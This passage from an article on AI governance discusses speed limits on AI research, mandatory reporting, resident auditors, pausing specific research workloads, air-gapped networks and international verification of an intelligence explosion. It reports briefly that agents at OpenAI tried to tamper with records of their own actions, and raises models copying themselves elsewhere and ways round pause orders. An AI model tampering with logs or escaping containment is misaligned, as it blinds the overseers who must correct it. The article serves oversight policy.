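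A speed limit wouldn't require anyone to work out how much of an acceleration came from AI, which is one of the hardest parts of applying Anthropic's threshold. Companies would have to slow down whether the cause was AI doing the research, a lucky discovery or a new supply of chips. The limit would also apply before AI reached any particular level, which is useful if nobody agrees where the dangerous levels are.

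The limit would still need a good measure of capability. It would also have to allow for uneven progress, since a company might train a model for three months and get the whole gain on the last day. Regulators could do this by averaging growth over several months. A three-month run could then improve effective compute by a factor of about 1.8, which is three months of growth at 21 percent a month.

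A harder problem is that companies could obey the limit while saving up discoveries. A company's AI systems might find a hundred better training methods while the company used only the few the limit allowed. If the limit ended, or the company decided to ignore it, the next training run could use all of them at once, causing a later but larger jump in capability than if there had been no limit. To prevent this, regulators would have to limit the research as well as the resulting models, and they would need to know what was happening inside the company.

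### Reporting and outside auditors

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far AI has automated their research. Chan's co-authors include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so some support for outside rules comes from people at the companies that would have to follow them.

The reports would cover the share of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithms are improving, since these could show that an explosion had begun. Companies would also explain how they decide to use a new model more widely in their research, where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how people oversee it. They would have to report incidents involving internal systems. Data on how companies divide their research spending would help outsiders estimate r, the returns to research effort.

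Citing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Chan and colleagues conclude that current mandatory reporting either doesn't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or doesn't specify which indicators to report. A company might therefore comply fully while disclosing little about whether AI had doubled the pace of its research.

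Even good indicators would come from the company itself. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluators to test new systems before companies use them internally, or placing auditors inside companies permanently. They compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and to the federal agency that supervises national banks. An auditor who is there every day can notice changes that happen between reports and doesn't have to rely on documents the company has chosen.

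METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms matter. METR could say publicly, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but nothing obliged Anthropic to produce better evidence before continuing.

Anthropic had even more control over a review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would never have learned of it unless someone was free to tell them.

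The November assessment had better terms. Anthropic could still make redactions, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and to say whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know how much they aren't seeing. A government auditor could go further by checking the redacted evidence on the public's behalf, without giving it to competitors.

Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. A company could pass such a review without anyone measuring how fast its research is going.

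Chan and colleagues think the strictest requirements make most sense for companies whose AI is among the best at AI research or exceeds some meaningful level of ability at it. If governments set the threshold too high, a fast-improving company could stay below it until shortly before an intelligence explosion, but a threshold that is too low would make small companies pay for audits that reveal little.

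### Stopping particular work

If an auditor finds that research is out of control, someone needs a way to stop it. Chan and colleagues propose that governments, AI companies and data center operators prepare ways to pause specific research workloads. An operator might shut down the agents working on a successor model, for example, while the chips that serve customers keep running. This would be much less disruptive than turning off the whole data center, so people might be more willing to pause the research when the evidence is uncertain.

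To pause research quickly, the operator would have to know which jobs are research, who has the authority to stop them, and how to save the work so it can resume later. The operator would also have to test these arrangements regularly, because even a short delay in getting permission could matter during a takeoff.

A company could evade such an order by labeling research as something else or moving it to another data center. The same model might also do research and other work on the same chips. The agents might interfere too. In the July incident at OpenAI, agents tried to tamper with records of their actions, so operators shouldn't rely only on records that AI systems can change.

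Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring some automated research to run on networks isolated from the internet. This would make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere or for anyone to steal it. It would also give operators a clear boundary around the work they might have to stop. But researchers would lose easy access to outside data and tools, and people who take results off the network could still bring something harmful out with them.

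A national rule doesn't bind companies in other countries. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways to verify international agreements before anyone needs them, so that each country could slow down without having to trust the others. Until then, countries could share information about incidents and agree to report early-warning signs.

Verification is easier for chips than for software. Large data centers are hard to hide because they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, whereas someone can carry a better algorithm on a small drive or remember it. Counting chips wouldn't show whether AI was using the same chips to make much faster progress, so inspectors would probably have to check what the chips were doing, without learning military or commercial secrets.

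Countries that agree to limit the pace of AI research would have to detect violations quickly. Suppose two countries agree to keep AI progress at today's pace, and one secretly lets it go ten times as fast. If the other finds out after a month, the cheater is about nine months ahead. After a year, the lead is nine years, and the agreement may no longer matter.

Chan and colleagues warn that a country that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead might threaten to attack first. They recommend that governments clarify whether and how they would try to deter others from scaling up automated research, and that they use war games to practice for a crisis. Clear warnings might prevent a misunderstanding, but a threat to destroy a rival's data centers could start a conflict.

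### Rivals, abuse of power and lost benefits

Anthropic's argument about rivals applies to almost every rule that covers only one company or country. A company that slows down doesn't lose its lead immediately, though. If it is six months ahead of its nearest rival and cuts its pace in half, the rival needs a year to catch up. The company could use that year for safety research. After that, it would fall behind unless it sped up again or had persuaded the rival to slow down too.

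The argument is strongest if the rival is close, careless and unlikely to respond to pressure. It is weaker if companies keep going mainly because each expects the others to. Then a shared rule could slow them all without changing who is ahead, and public commitments by one company might help bring it about. Altman and Brockman's proposal suggests that OpenAI would consider this. Anthropic might too, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a joint slowdown of AI development, as Cornelißen reports.

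Governments could abuse the power to halt research. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow down every company except one it favors. During a takeoff, a few months' head start could be a large advantage, so even a brief pause for everyone else might determine who controls the most capable AI. A government that could inspect every company might also use what it learned to build its own systems in secret.

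Clear triggers would make such abuse harder, because officials would have to show that a company had met a published condition before they could stop its work. It would also help to apply the same condition to government projects and to require a court or an independent body to confirm any pause within days. But each safeguard takes time, and a fixed trigger may miss an unexpected danger. People who fear a runaway explosion will want officials to have more discretion than people who mainly fear a government taking control.

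Delay would also postpone benefits. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades earlier than the current pace of progress would. Suppose a one-year delay led to a million deaths because treatments arrived later. With about eight billion people in the world, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than one in 8,000, even without counting future generations.

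A year's pause might achieve that small reduction in risk if the company used the time for safety research and its rivals also waited. But if a less careful rival took the lead, the risk could rise, and people would also have lost a year of better medicine.

How long a limit delays the benefits of AI also depends on how strict it is. A limit that let AI progress at twice its old pace would bring ten years' worth of advances in five, so people would get the benefits sooner than if humans had done the research alone. They would wait several years longer for the later benefits than in an explosion that took a few months. The slower pace would give companies and governments time to see what each new generation of AI could do before it helped build the next.
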